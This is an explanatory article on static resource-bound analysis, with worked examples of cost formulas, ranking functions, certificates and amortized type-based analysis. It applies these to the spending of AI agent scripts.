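# Predicting What Code Will Cost Before It Runs: Static Resource Bounds and Spending Limits for Agent Scripts

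## What is a resource bound, and why can no tool find one for every program?

Static resource analysis works out how much time, memory or other resource a program can use by examining its text, without running it. The analyser follows the branches and loops that a run could take and derives a limit that holds for every run. Engineers use such limits to show that the software behind a car's brakes or airbags reacts in time. Researchers have also applied the method to smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. A newer candidate is the agent script, a program that an AI agent writes or runs to carry out a task by calling tools, paid services and language models. Such a script can spend its owner's money as it runs, so the owner has good reason to want a limit beforehand.

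The resources that matter here are time, memory, calls to outside services, and money. Calculating the money spent requires prices as well as a count of what the script uses. Providers can change their prices at any time, so a script that makes the same calls can cost more next month than it does today.

### Cost models and symbolic bounds

Hoffmann and Jost (2022), in *Two decades of automatic amortized resource analysis*, define a resource as a quantity, such as time or space, that a program consumes while it runs. Measuring that quantity requires a cost model, which assigns a number of units to each basic operation. It might count one unit per processor cycle, or one unit per function call and nothing for anything else. Many research tools let the programmer specify resource use in the code with a command named `tick`. In Hoffmann and Jost's small language, `tick q` consumes q units, and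 a negative q gives units back.

A resource bound is a proved upper limit on what a program can consume under a stated cost model. The limit usually depends on the input, so analysers express it as a symbolic bound, a formula in the sizes of the inputs. *An Approach to Static Performance Guarantees for Programs with Run-time Checks* (Klemen, Stulova and colleagues, 2018) gives one for a short program that reverses a list. For a list of L elements, the bound is 0.5L² + 1.5L + 1 steps, or 66 steps for ten elements. Adding checks that test the arguments of every call while the program runs raises the bound to 0.5L³ + 7L² + 14.5L + 8, or 1,353 steps for ten elements. The formulas also show that the checks turn quadratic growth into cubic growth, so the gap widens with longer lists.

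The same method works for money. *User-Definable Resource Usage Bounds Analysis for Java Bytecode* (Navas, Méndez-Lojo and Hermenegildo, 2009) analyses a program that encodes a list of text messages and sends them at an assumed price of 2 cents a character. The programmer annotates the sending method with this price, and the encoder with a note that encoding makes a text at most six times longer. From these two facts the analyser derives a bound of 6s² − 6s cents, where s is the size of the message list, measured as the length of its longest chain of links. A list of size 10 costs at most $5.40. The formula is quadratic because Navas and colleagues set no maximum length for a single message. If the carrier raised its price to 3 cents a character, the bound would become 9s² − 9s cents, or $8.10 for the same list, with no change to what the program does.

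### A bound, an estimate and a cap

Frontull, Meitinger and Moser (2026), in *Inferring Empirical Sound Resource Bounds via Symbolic Execution and Linear Programming*, use a small program named dyade, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in another. In Python it looks roughly like this:

```python
def dyade(xs, ys):
    rows = []
    for x in xs:                           # 1 tick per row
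        rows.append([x * y for y in ys])   # 1 tick per product
    return rows
```

If the first list has M elements and the second has L, the program builds M rows, each taking 1 + L ticks, so the bound is M + ML. For lists of three and four elements, the bound is 3 + 12 = 15 ticks, which matches an actual run.

This bound is sound, meaning no run can exceed it, provided the stated assumptions hold. It is also tight, meaning some run reaches or nearly reaches it. The formula 2M + 2ML would also be sound, but it would allow 30 ticks for a job that takes 15. The number 15 is not a bound for the program, since two lists of four elements take 20 ticks. A loose bound can still be useful, but an unsound one fails on exactly the runs the user wanted protection against. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, a survey by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues of methods for bounding running time, judges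 analysis tools on both soundness and tightness, and criticizes the literature for often blurring the longest possible running time with estimates of it.

An estimate is a forecast of resource use that a run may exceed. Suppose a user has mostly run dyade on lists of two and three elements, which take 8 ticks, and forecasts 8 for the next run. If that run gets lists of three and four elements, it takes 15 ticks, so the forecast was reasonable but too low. Estimates for AI agents are of this kind. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) had a coding agent study a software task without carrying it out, then predict how many tokens it would use. (Tokens are the units of text that providers use to bill for language models.) The agent also had to give a confidence between 0 and 1, which suggests that the prediction carries no guarantee.

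A cap is a limit that some mechanism enforces during the run by refusing or stopping further work. It depends on a meter, which counts consumption as the program runs. If dyade runs on lists of three and four elements with a cap of 10 ticks, the first two rows use 5 ticks each and the cap blocks the third. The run stays within the limit, but the user has used 10 ticks and has no finished table. The user could have compared the bound, 15 ticks, with the cap before the run. Caps also depend on when the meter counts. In the experiments in *Token Budgets* (2026), controls that added up the cost after each model call overshot their limit, on average, by the cost of the call that crossed it, because a check made after a call cannot refuse that call.

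### A script that spends money

Suppose an agent script sorts a company's support tickets. It fetches up to 200 tickets and calls a language model once for each. For each urgent ticket, it tries up to three times to send a paid text message to the engineer on duty.

```python
tickets = fetch_tickets(limit=200)
for ticket in tickets:
    answer = ask_model(PROMPT + ticket.text)
    if answer.urgent:
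        for attempt in range(3):
            sent = send_text(ON_CALL, answer.summary)
            if sent:
                break
```

The script's cost depends partly on the numbers 200 and 3, which appear in the code. It also depends on the length of each ticket, the length of the model's answers, and prices, none of which the code gives. The eight lines also don't show whether the carrier charges for failed attempts or whether `ask_model` silently retries requests that time out.

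One way to find out is to run the script and look at the invoice. Programmers do this systematically by profiling, which means running the program on sample inputs and recording what each part consumes. Profiling needs no proof and works on any program that runs, but its results hold only for the inputs tried. A trial on a quiet day, with 40 short tickets and one urgent case whose text message went through at once, doesn't test the third attempt or a load near 200 tickets. Klemen and colleagues point out that finding the worst case by profiling can take a long time and is impossible in general. Measurement therefore tends to underestimate the worst case, which is the dangerous direction. Wilhelm and colleagues explain that the longest observed time will usually be shorter than the longest possible time, but they found that measurement was still the common method in most of industry when they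 wrote their survey.

Frontull and colleagues take a middle approach with their tool, Compas. It explores every path that a program can take on inputs up to a chosen size, such as all pairs of lists with at most four elements, and records the resource use of each. It then fits a formula that lies on or above every recorded value. For dyade it recovers M + ML exactly. They call the formula "empirically sound", meaning that it never falls below the program's true resource use for any input in the explored range. Beyond that range the formula is an extrapolation, though a much better founded one than a handful of test runs would give.

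### Why no analyser works for every program

No tool can take any program and either return a static bound that covers all its runs or correctly report that none exists. Suppose an analyser could always decide correctly whether a program has a finite bound. For any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that ignores its own input and runs P on x, using one tick per step. If P halts on x after 900 steps, every run of Q uses about 900 ticks, so Q has a finite bound. If P runs forever on x, so does Q, and Q has no finite bound. Deciding whether Q has a finite bound would therefore also decide whether P halts on x. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can settle this question, the halting problem, for every P and x, so the analyser cannot exist.

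The same argument applies to resources other than time, such as money. Let P be a program that only computes and makes no paid calls, and let Q run P on x and then send paid text messages in an endless loop. Q spends nothing if P never halts on x, and otherwise its spending has no limit. A tool that could always decide whether a script's spending has a limit would therefore also solve the halting problem.

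Checking a limit that the user names in advance runs into the same obstacle as finding one. Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, runs in constant, polynomial or exponential time. He also showed that no algorithm can check whether a machine with several tapes stays within T(n) steps on inputs of length n, if T(n) is at least n + 1 for every n.

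His construction takes any machine H and builds a new machine that uses its input only as a counter. On an input of length n, the new machine imitates n + 1 steps of H. If H halts within those steps, the new machine loops forever; otherwise it stops. The new machine therefore stays within the limit n + 1 on every input exactly when H never halts.

Some limits can still be checked. We can test whether a machine always stops within five steps by running it on every input of up to five characters, because it cannot read any further in five steps. For single-tape machines, Gajser found an algorithm that checks any limit of the form Cn + D. Neither exception helps much with spending limits. When only some operations carry a price, a program can compute for any length of time before its first paid call, so no general method can determine whether a script ever spends a cent.

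All these theorems concern tools that must work for every program. A tool may still be able to bound a particular program, and many are easy to bound. The ticket script, for example, halts as long as the services it calls return an answer.

### Ways round the limit

An analyser can stay sound by returning "unknown" for programs it cannot bound. Infer's *Cost* checker, part of a static analyser from Meta, does this when a program's resource use depends on a call into a library that the checker has no model for. It does not handle recursion, where a function calls itself. How often a tool fails to find a bound depends on the programs. Frontull and colleagues report that RaML, a research tool that infers bounds for programs in a functional language, failed or ran out of time on 10 of the 39 programs in RaML's own benchmark suite. Some of the ten use few resources. For one of them, FoldSum, Compas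 fitted a resource use of just 3 + 4M ticks. An "unknown" is therefore weak evidence that a program uses a lot of resources, and whoever relies on the analyser still has to choose between refusing the program and running it under a cap.

Language designers can also remove the constructs that cause the problem. Programmers of real-time systems, which must react within a fixed deadline, work under similar restrictions. Wilhelm and colleagues describe how they avoid recursion or limit its depth explicitly, and give every loop a maximum number of repetitions. If a language is weak enough, an analyser can succeed on every program in it. Ben-Amram and Hamilton, in *Tight Polynomial Worst-Case Bounds for Loop Programs* (2019), solved the bound problem completely for one such core language. Their method finds how large an integer variable can become by the end of a program. Since a variable can count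 visits to a chosen line, the method can also bound the number of calls to a particular function or service. Their algorithm ignores constant factors for simplicity, so it gives a rate of growth rather than a figure to compare with a budget in dollars, although they note that an extension with explicit constants is possible.

The programmer can instead supply the missing facts as annotations, such as that a loop repeats at most 50 times or that a string never exceeds 2,000 characters. Navas and colleagues relied on two such facts in the text-message program, the price per character and the sixfold limit on encoding. Annotations let an analyser handle code that it could not bound alone. They suit programs that call outside services, because the analyser has no access to those services' code. But a wrong annotation can produce a wrong bound. Klemen and colleagues state that their analyser assumes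 the cost model it receives is correct. If the programmer writes 2 cents and the carrier charges 3, the bound will be wrong even though the analyser derived it correctly. The ticket script would need several annotations before any tool could bound its cost in dollars, among them a maximum ticket length, a maximum answer length, the current prices, and a guarantee that `fetch_tickets` respects its limit of 200.

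## How is a loop turned into a cost formula?

Even with annotations such as a limit of 200 tickets, an analyser must still work out how often each paid line runs. A line outside any loop runs at most once per call to its function, while a line inside a loop can run on every pass. The classical method bounds the number of passes, works out the cost of each pass, and combines the two into a formula. *CrossCheck I* (Dall'Olio, 2026), which presents the theory behind a compiler plugin that bounds the cost of C and C++ functions, traces the automatic derivation of such formulas to Ben Wegbreit's 1975 paper *Mechanical Program Analysis*.

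Later researchers split the job between a front end, which translates the program into cost equations, and a solver, which looks for a formula that satisfies them. The equations express the cost of a loop or function in terms of the cost of whatever runs next. Because the two parts are separate, the same solver can work with any language that has a front end. Two such solvers are PUBS, from Elvira Albert and colleagues, and CoFloCo, from Antonio Flores-Montoya and Reiner Hähnle. GASTAP applies the method to smart contracts.

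### Comparing every pair of documents

Suppose an agent script looks for duplicates among n documents by asking a language model to compare each document with all the earlier ones.

```python
def find_duplicates(docs):
    n = len(docs)
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        j = 0
        while j < i:
            ask_model(docs[i], docs[j])   # 1 call
            j = j + 1
        i = i + 1
```

The analyser first splits the function into blocks, which are stretches of code with no branch inside them, and draws an arrow from each block to every block that can follow it. In the resulting control-flow graph, a loop appears as a cycle. Here the cycle for `j` is inside the cycle for `i`.

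Next, the analyser uses the cost model to assign a cost to each block. If we count only model calls, the block with `ask_model` has a cost of 1 and every other block has a cost of 0. Where the code branches, the analyser counts only the arm with the higher cost.

The analyser then records size relations, which describe how the sizes change along each arrow. Here, `j` rises by 1 on each inner pass, `i` rises by 1 on each outer pass, and `n` stays the same. The analyser also looks for invariants, which are statements that hold every time a run reaches a given point. One invariant is that `i` lies between 0 and n − 1 whenever the inner loop starts.

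To limit the number of passes, the analyser needs a ranking function, a quantity that falls on every pass and is above zero whenever another pass begins. In Dall'Olio's version of the rule, this quantity is a whole number that starts at V and falls by at least Δ each time. The loop then makes at most V/Δ passes, rounded up, or none if V is zero or below. This holds because the quantity has fallen by at least (k − 1)Δ when pass k begins and must still be above zero, so (k − 1)Δ is less than V. For the outer loop, n − i works because it starts at n and falls by 1, so there are at most n passes. For the inner loop, i − j starts at i, so there are at most i passes.

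The analyser can now write the cost equations:

```
Outer(i)    = Inner(i, 0) + Outer(i + 1)    if i < n
Outer(i)    = 0                             if i >= n
Inner(i, j) = 1 + Inner(i, j + 1)           if j < i
Inner(i, j) = 0                             if j >= i
```

The inner equations add 1 for each value of `j` from 0 to i − 1, so Inner(i, 0) = i. Substituting this into the outer equations gives 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1), which is n(n − 1)/2. For 200 documents, the bound is 19,900 calls. The script never skips a comparison, so every run on 200 documents makes exactly that many calls.

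Albert, in *Resource Consumption Bounds*, calls a formula of this kind non-asymptotic. The asymptotic bound O(n²) would cover both n²/2 calls and 50n² calls.

### How a solver finds a ranking function

A person can see that n − i falls on every pass. An analyser usually starts from a template, such as V = a·i + b·n + c, and uses a solver to find values of a, b and c that make V a ranking function. The two conditions must hold for every i and n that satisfy the loop's test, and the solver can't try all of them. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, makes this unnecessary. If a set of linear inequalities can all hold together, another linear inequality follows from them exactly when we can derive it by adding non-negative multiples of them and perhaps loosening the result. The solver therefore only has to find a, b, c and the multipliers.

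The template determines which loops the analyser can handle and how well. A binary search over 1,000 items halves the range on each pass, so it needs at most 10 passes, but a linear template can only give a bound proportional to the number of items. CrossCheck, Dall'Olio's plugin, has an extra rule that gives a logarithmic bound for quantities that shrink by a constant factor. The rule doesn't recognise binary search, where the shrinking quantity is the difference between two variables. *CrossCheck II* (2026), Dall'Olio's evaluation of the plugin, reports that the plugin allowed 29 passes for a binary search loop whose benchmark states a maximum of 4.

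### Where the slack comes from

Many analysers multiply the maximum number of passes for each loop instead of adding up the passes one by one. In `find_duplicates`, the outer loop makes n passes and the inner loop makes at most n − 1, so the product is n(n − 1), or 39,800 calls for 200 documents. This counts 199 comparisons for every document, although the first document has none and the second has one. With four documents, the true count is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, while the product is 4 × 3 = 12. If a call cost 1 cent, the bound for 200 documents would be $199 using the sum and $398 using the product, so an owner with $250 to spend who relied on the product would turn down a script that fits the budget.

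Lu, Chang and Trivedi explain in *Selectively-Amortized Resource Bounding* why analysers accept this loss. Proving an exact bound requires an invariant for the running total, and such invariants are often polynomials, which are hard for tools to find. For `find_duplicates`, the invariant is that the script has made i(i − 1)/2 + j calls whenever it reaches the inner test. The product bound requires only the linear facts about `i` and `j`.

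Lu and colleagues propose a compromise, which they illustrate with a program that fills in templates. For each template, the program copies a text piece by piece and replaces the tags between the pieces. Suppose there are 20 templates, and the text has 10,000 characters and 50 tags. The 51 pieces don't overlap, so together they have at most 10,000 characters per template. The method adds up the pieces within each pass of the outer loop and multiplies only across templates, which gives a bound of 200,000 copied characters, not counting the replacements. It needs only linear invariants. Multiplying across both loops would give 20 × 51 × 10,000, or 10.2 million, because any one piece could be almost as long as the whole text.

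Other tools address the same slack differently. CoFloCo breaks a loop into phases and bounds each phase separately. In Dall'Olio's tests, its bound for a bubble sort program was 40,798 steps, compared with 59,900 from KoAT2, an analyser that alternates between bounding running time and bounding the sizes of variables. Potential-based inference attaches credit to the data instead of counting passes.

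A bound is also looser when the analysis doesn't know how the function will be called. For ludcmp, a benchmark program that solves a small system of equations, Dall'Olio's plugin gave a bound of 22,961,019 cost units when it had to allow for every size the function accepts, and 4,903 when it took the size from the actual call.

### What breaks the method

Unknown sizes cause most of the failures. Dall'Olio ran the plugin without annotations on 29 small programs from TACLeBench, a collection for research on running time, and it found no general bound for 87 of their 220 loops. In 55 of these, a variable in the loop's test had no known range. In another 27, the test didn't depend on any integer variable that the plugin tracks, and in the other 5 the ranges were known but the plugin found no ranking function. The effect is larger in library code, because callers choose the sizes. The plugin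 bounded 161 of the 786 functions in Arm's CMSIS-DSP signal-processing library as they stood. It bounded 616 when Dall'Olio assumed that every integer input without a declared range lay between 1 and 1,024, and also supplied neighbouring files and costs for two memory functions.

Aliasing, where two names refer to the same data, can make a bound wrong rather than missing:

```python
def collect(todo, found):
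    for doc in todo:
        found.append(find_related(doc))
```

If the two lists are separate, the loop makes one pass for each item in `todo`. If the caller passes the same non-empty list twice, every pass lengthens the list that the loop is reading, and the loop runs until memory runs out. An analyser that assumes the lists are separate would report a bound of one pass per original item. CrossCheck makes a similar assumption about certain values it reads through pointers, and states that assumption in its output.

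In mutual recursion, two functions call each other, as when a planner calls a worker and the worker calls the planner for subtasks. The analyser must find a quantity that decreases over each full cycle, even if it increases inside one of the functions. Dall'Olio's theory doesn't cover this case.

Loops that multiply variables are also hard to bound. A loop with the test `i * i <= n` makes about √n passes if `i` starts at 1 and rises by 1. Infer can't derive bounds with square roots, because it tracks ranges only as sums of variables with constant multipliers. KoAT2 was the only tool in Dall'Olio's comparison to bound a benchmark function with this test. No tool can handle every loop that multiplies variables, because a method for deciding whether such loops end would also decide whether any polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no method can do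 that for all equations.

A missing bound can mean that every run ends but the tool has no formula, or that some run may never end. The code often shows which:

| Loop | Do its runs end? | Formula for the number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| `while i * i <= n: i += 1`, from i = 1 | Always | √n rounded down, but many tools find none |
| `for i in range(service.count())` | Always, once the service has answered | None in the script's own inputs |
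| `while not job.done(): wait()` | Only if the service eventually reports success | None |
| `i = 0`, then `while i != 1: i = 0` | Never | None can exist |

The last loop returns to exactly the same state after each pass, so it never ends, and no quantity computed from that state can keep falling. A failed search for a ranking function does not prove that a loop never ends, because the search covers only certain forms of formula.

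An annotation that limits the outside value is enough to bound the loop in the second row. Dall'Olio saw the same effect on programs from a competition for complexity analysers. Once a script restricted inputs and outside values to between −1,000 and 1,000, the plugin bounded eleven programs that have no bound in terms of their inputs alone. The polling loop in the third row needs a different change, such as a maximum number of attempts in the code.

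A loop that never ends can still have a spending bound. For example, a monitoring script might run forever but lower a counter before each paid call and stop making calls when the counter reaches zero. If the counter starts at 50, the script makes at most 50 paid calls. An analyser that multiplies the cost of a pass by the maximum number of passes will fail here because the number of passes has no limit, which Lu and colleagues count as a drawback of the method. An analyser that tracks the counter can prove the bound of 50.

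### Infer's cost checker

Infer's cost checker applies some of these ideas to ordinary code, but mainly to warn developers when a change raises a program's cost. Infer gives each instruction a symbolic cost and derives a formula for each function. In Infer's documentation, a short Java loop over a list costs 8|list| + 16, where |list| is the list's length. If a developer adds a call inside the loop to a function whose cost grows linearly with its argument, the total becomes quadratic. Infer compares the two versions and reports the rise from O(|list|) to O(|list|²) as a complexity increase. It has a separate category for increases on the thread that draws the user interface, where slow code can freeze the screen.

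The developer learns about the problem while they still remember the change. But this check would not flag a change from one model call per item to three, because the complexity class would still be O(|list|) even though the bill tripled.

Dall'Olio also ran Infer on the TACLeBench programs. Infer found a finite cost for 204 of 267 functions, more than CrossCheck (165), KoAT2 (142) or CoFloCo (139), mainly because it carries sizes from a call into the function it calls. These costs are not all upper bounds, since Infer reported a constant cost for a recursive Fibonacci function, whose running time grows exponentially. A developer looking for slowdowns would miss a warning because of such an error, but someone who used the figure to approve spending could let through an unlimited bill. The comparison covers small benchmark programs, so it doesn't measure how many slow changes the checker has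 caught at Meta.

### Bounds that a small program can check

Analysers are large programs and can have bugs. As a safeguard, an analyser can supply a certificate, which is a proof of its bound that a much smaller program can check. George Necula introduced this idea in 1997 as proof-carrying code. It works well for loops because checking a ranking function is far easier than finding one.

For the outer loop of `find_duplicates`, the certificate would give n − i as the ranking function. The checker confirms that n − i equals n at the start, that the test i < n makes it at least 1, and that each pass lowers it by 1. The certificate also contains the multipliers from Farkas' lemma, so these checks need only integer arithmetic. If a faulty analyser produced n − i − 5, the checker would reject it because the value is −4 when the last pass begins. If it produced n − i + 100, the checker would accept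 a bound of n + 100 passes, which is loose but sound.

A person working with a tool can also produce the proof. *Execution Time Program Verification With Tight Bounds* (Silva, Barbosa and Florido, 2022) defines a logic for proving that a program, started under a given condition, ends within a given time and leaves another condition true. The accompanying tool turns each claim into a list of mathematical goals and sends them to EasyCrypt, a proof tool made for cryptography. The logic can prove upper bounds on running time, and it can prove exact running times if both arms of every branch take the same time.

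CrossCheck automates both steps, with a plugin that proposes a bound and a certificate for it, and a checker that tests the certificate without a solver. The checker also has a rule for loops like those in `find_duplicates`, where each outer pass does more work than the one before. With n fixed at 200 and only comparisons counted, the rule gives 200 × 200 − (200 × 201)/2 = 19,900. If n is a parameter of the function, the rule doesn't apply and the checker uses a product instead.

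Dall'Olio proved in Lean 4, which checks proofs mechanically, that any certificate the checker accepts limits the cost of every run of the program written in it, including runs that never end. The proof doesn't cover the plugin's translation of C code into that program. An earlier version of the plugin mishandled a kind of C variable that keeps its value between calls, so the checker accepted a certificate for a program that differed from the C function, an error Dall'Olio has since fixed. A second safeguard compares each certificate with a separately produced description of the source code, and 152 of the 161 certificates from the TACLeBench programs passed.

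Those 161 certificates cover all but four of the 165 functions the plugin bounded. In tests, none of the plugin's loop bounds was lower than the number of passes observed, either when the benchmarks ran or in 1.23 million runs of randomly generated programs. When one number was changed in each of 2,029 copies of valid certificates, the checker rejected 1,983 copies, and the bounds in the 46 it accepted still held in every test run. CrossCheck certified bounds for all inputs in only 147 of the 553 competition programs, while KoAT2 bounded 288 and CoFloCo 264, though neither produced certificates in the comparison.

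Both CrossCheck papers are November 2026 preprints by one author, Dall'Olio. Anthropic's Claude, an AI coding assistant, wrote the plugin, much of the Lean development and the tests, and drafted the text of the evaluation, which Dall'Olio then read and took responsibility for. Lean's own checker verifies the proofs regardless of who wrote them, but a reader must still judge whether the theorems state the right thing. The tests have no such independent check, and Dall'Olio acknowledges that the random programs come from the same source as the tool. The general approach has earlier support. In 2013, Sandrine Blazy, André Maroneze and David Pichardie verified a loop-bound analysis in Coq, another proof system.

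When the programmer supplies a cost for outside code, the checker labels it as assumed. In a C version of `find_duplicates`, it could confirm the count of 19,900 comparisons for 200 documents, but not the cost of each comparison.

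## How does automatic amortized resource analysis read a bound off a program's types?

Automatic amortized resource analysis (AARA) attaches imaginary credit to the data a program handles and checks that this credit covers all the resources the program uses, without counting the passes of a loop. The credit present at the start is then a bound on the program's resource use. Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost introduced the method in 2003 to bound the memory use of functional programs, which build new data instead of changing old data in place. (Martin Hofmann is not Jan Hoffmann, who wrote the survey with Jost and co-wrote most of the later papers described below.) The amounts of credit are part of the program's types, the labels such as "list of integers" that a compiler uses to reject faulty programs before they run.

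### Credit in a queue

The idea of credit comes from a hand calculation, the potential method, which Robert Tarjan described in 1985. A queue shows how it works. It returns items in the order they arrived, and programmers often build one from two lists:

```python
def add(back, item):
    back.append(item)                  # 1 unit

def remove(back, front):
    if not front:
        while back:
            front.append(back.pop())   # 1 unit per item moved
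    return front.pop()
```

Suppose each `append` uses 1 unit and nothing else uses any. Adding an item then uses 1 unit. Removing one usually uses none, but when `front` is empty the program first moves every item over from `back`, using 1 unit per item. If a program makes 100 additions and 100 removals, a single removal may move 100 items. Counting every operation at its worst case therefore gives 100 × 1 + 100 × 100 = 10,100 units. For n additions and n removals, the total is n + n², which is quadratic.

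The program actually does far less work, because it moves each item at most once. The potential method accounts for this by charging 2 units for every addition. One unit covers the `append`, and the other stays with the item as credit. A removal that moves k items uses k units, which the credits on those items cover, so the method charges nothing for the removal itself.

The potential of the queue is its total credit, which here equals the number of items in `back`. The charge for an operation is its actual cost plus the change in potential:

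| Operation | Actual cost | Potential afterwards | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| add a | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| add b | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| add c | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| remove a | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| remove b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| remove c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The costs and the charges both add up to 6. If the potential starts at zero and never becomes negative, the charges always add up to at least the actual cost. So n additions and n removals cost at most 2n units. For n = 100, that bound is 200 instead of 10,100.

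Tarjan's method accepts any function of the program's state as the potential, and a person has to find one that works. AARA allows only functions that types can express, which makes the search small enough for a solver. Hofmann reached the idea by another route. In 2000 he described a language in which a program receives free memory cells as part of its input, uses one for every list element it creates, and can get one back when it takes a list apart. Jost's diploma thesis showed how to infer the number of cells automatically, and plain numbers replaced the cells. According to Hoffmann and Jost, a colleague, Olha Shkaravska, pointed out the similarity to Tarjan's method only around 2004, after the first paper had appeared.

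### Types that carry credit

In AARA, `L^p(A)` is the type of a list whose elements have type `A` and each carry p units of credit. A list of n elements holds p × n units, plus any credit inside the elements. If a program uses 2 units on every report and 1 unit on every page, the type `L^2(L^1(page))` describes a list of reports with enough credit to run it. For three reports of 5, 10 and 20 pages, the credit is 2 × 3 + 1 × 35 = 41 units. A bound based only on the number of reports and the length of the longest one would allow 3 × (2 + 20) = 66 units.

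A function type has two further numbers. The type `A -[q/q']-> B` means that a call needs q units on top of the credit in its argument, and leaves q′ units on top of the credit in its result. Typing rules then fix what each step of a program does to the credit:

| Step | Effect on the available credit |
|---|---|
| `tick q` | Uses q units |
| Put an element on a list of type `L^p(A)` | Sets aside p units |
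| Take the first element off such a list | Frees p units |
| Create an empty list | None |
| Use one list in two places | Splits p into p₁ for one use and p₂ for the other |

The last rule, called sharing, stops the analysis from using the same credit twice. If a program reads a list in two separate passes that each use 1 unit per element, each element needs 2 units. Functions hold no credit of their own, because a program can call a function any number of times and would reuse the stored credit on every call.

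The credit exists only in the analysis. In this notation, the queue's potential corresponds to giving `back` the type `L^1(item)` and `front` the type `L^0(item)`.

### One inference in full

Suppose a script summarises a list of documents at 1 cent each and then reviews every summary at 2 cents each. In OCaml, a functional language, the two passes look like this, with one cent as the unit:

```ocaml
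let rec summarise_all docs =
  match docs with
  | [] -> []
  | d :: rest ->
      tick 1;
      let s = summarise d in
      let others = summarise_all rest in
      s :: others

let rec review_all summaries =
  match summaries with
  | [] -> ()
  | s :: rest -> tick 2; review s; review_all rest
```

The `match` separates an empty list from one with a first element and a rest, and `s :: others` puts `s` at the front of `others`. We assume `summarise` and `review` use no resources beyond those counted by the ticks.

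The analyser starts with ordinary type inference, as a compiler would. It finds that `summarise_all` takes a list of documents and returns a list of summaries. It then puts an unknown number in every place where a credit can stand:

```
summarise_all : L^p(doc) -[q/q']-> L^r(summary)
```

Here p is the credit that each document must carry, and r is the credit that each summary will carry for later use. For an empty list, the function starts with q units and must leave q′, so q ≥ q′. For a non-empty list, the analyser follows the credit through the code:

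| Step | Credit left | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Start | q | |
| Take off the first document | q + p | |
| `tick 1` | q + p − 1 | q + p ≥ 1 |
| Call `summarise_all rest` | p − 1 + q′ | q + p − 1 ≥ q |
| Put `s` on the result | p − 1 + q′ − r | p − 1 + q′ ≥ r |
| Return | | p − 1 + q′ − r ≥ q′ |

The fourth row can use the type that the analyser is still trying to establish because the inner call is a shorter run than the outer one, so a proof can use induction on the length of the run. That row's condition simplifies to p ≥ 1, and the last row's to p ≥ 1 + r. When q = q′ = 0, p ≥ 1 + r implies all the other conditions.

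The same steps for `review_all` show that each summary must carry at least 2 units, so r ≥ 2. All these conditions are linear inequalities, so a standard linear programming solver can quickly find the smallest starting credit that satisfies them. The solution is r = 2 and p = 3, with no extra credit at the start. The two passes together cost at most 3n cents, or $6 for 200 documents, and every run reaches this bound.

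The value of r depends on what the rest of the program does with the summaries. If the script only saved them, r would be 0 and p would be 1. *Exponential Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis* (Kahn and Hoffmann, 2020) gives two types for a function that adds an element to the end of a list. The function needs 1 unit of credit per existing element if no later step spends credit on the result, and 2 units if a later step spends 1 unit per element. Both types are correct, and the surrounding program determines which one is useful.

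Sometimes the credits can be placed on either of two inputs. *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (Chu, Guo and Hoffmann, 2026) gives the example of a function that measures the distance between two lists of coordinates. It goes down both lists together and stops when one ends, so its cost is the length of the shorter list. The types cannot express a minimum, but they can require the credits on the two lists to add up to at least 1 per position. The solver then uses the split that minimizes the credit the whole program needs. If the first list has 10 coordinates and the second has 1,000, the possible bounds range from 10 to 1,000.

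Credits can also be fractions. A function that takes elements off a list two at a time and uses 1 unit per pair needs half a unit per element. Hofmann disliked this, because a program can't receive half a memory cell. He and Jost proved that whole-number solutions always follow from the fractional ones for the linear programs their analysis produces.

### Quadratic bounds from linear constraints

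With a fixed credit per element, AARA can only find bounds that grow in proportion to the size of the data. Comparing every pair of documents costs n(n − 1)/2 calls, so it needs something more. For this, a list type can carry two numbers. A list of type `L^(q1,q2)(A)` with n elements holds

q₁·n + q₂·C(n,2)

units, where C(n,2) = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among n elements. One way to picture the second term is that every element carries q₂ units for each element after it.

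Taking the first element off a list of n + 1 elements must not create or lose credit. Among n + 1 elements there are n pairs that include the first one and C(n,2) pairs that do not, so C(n + 1, 2) = n + C(n,2). The credit on the whole list is therefore

q₁(n + 1) + q₂·C(n + 1, 2) = q₁ + (q₁ + q₂)·n + q₂·C(n,2).

The three terms on the right give the typing rule. The match frees q₁ units, and the remaining list of n elements has the annotation (q₁ + q₂, q₂). Both numbers in this annotation are sums of the original numbers, so the conditions are still linear even though the bound is quadratic.

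In OCaml, the pairwise comparison is a function that compares the first document with all the others and then continues with the rest:

```ocaml
let rec compare_all docs =
  match docs with
  | [] -> ()
  | d :: rest ->
      compare_with d rest;     (* tick 1 per element of rest *)
      compare_all rest
```

Let (*a*, *b*) be the unknown annotation on `docs`. The match frees *a* units and gives `rest` the annotation (*a* + *b*, *b*). The program uses `rest` twice, so the sharing rule splits this annotation between the two uses. `compare_with` needs (1, 0), or 1 unit per element, and the inner call to `compare_all` needs (*a*, *b*) again. The conditions are therefore *a* + *b* ≥ 1 + *a* and *b* ≥ *b*, which simplify to *b* ≥ 1. The smallest solution is *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the bound for *n* documents is C(*n*, 2) calls, or 19,900 calls for 200 documents.

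With four documents, the credit starts at C(4,2) = 6. After the first pattern match, the remaining three documents hold 1 × 3 + 1 × C(3,2) = 6 units. Three units cover the first three comparisons, and the inner call requires exactly the other three.

This is the exact count, and AARA finds it without searching for a polynomial invariant because the typing rule for lists already contains the required identity. Using C(n,2) instead of n² also matters, because n(n − 1)/2 written in ordinary powers is n²/2 − n/2, which has a negative coefficient. The analysis allows only non-negative coefficients, as a simple way to ensure that no list ever holds negative credit.

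Some bounds include products of input sizes. If a script joins a list of n old documents to a list of m new ones and compares every pair in the result, it makes C(n,2) + n·m + C(m,2) comparisons, and the middle term depends on both lists. Hoffmann and Jost describe a similar function, which joins two lists and then sorts the result. The version of AARA that gives each list its own polynomial finds no bound for it, although a looser bound without the n·m term exists. A version published in 2011 allows products of sizes and can bound such programs tightly.

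### What the soundness theorem guarantees

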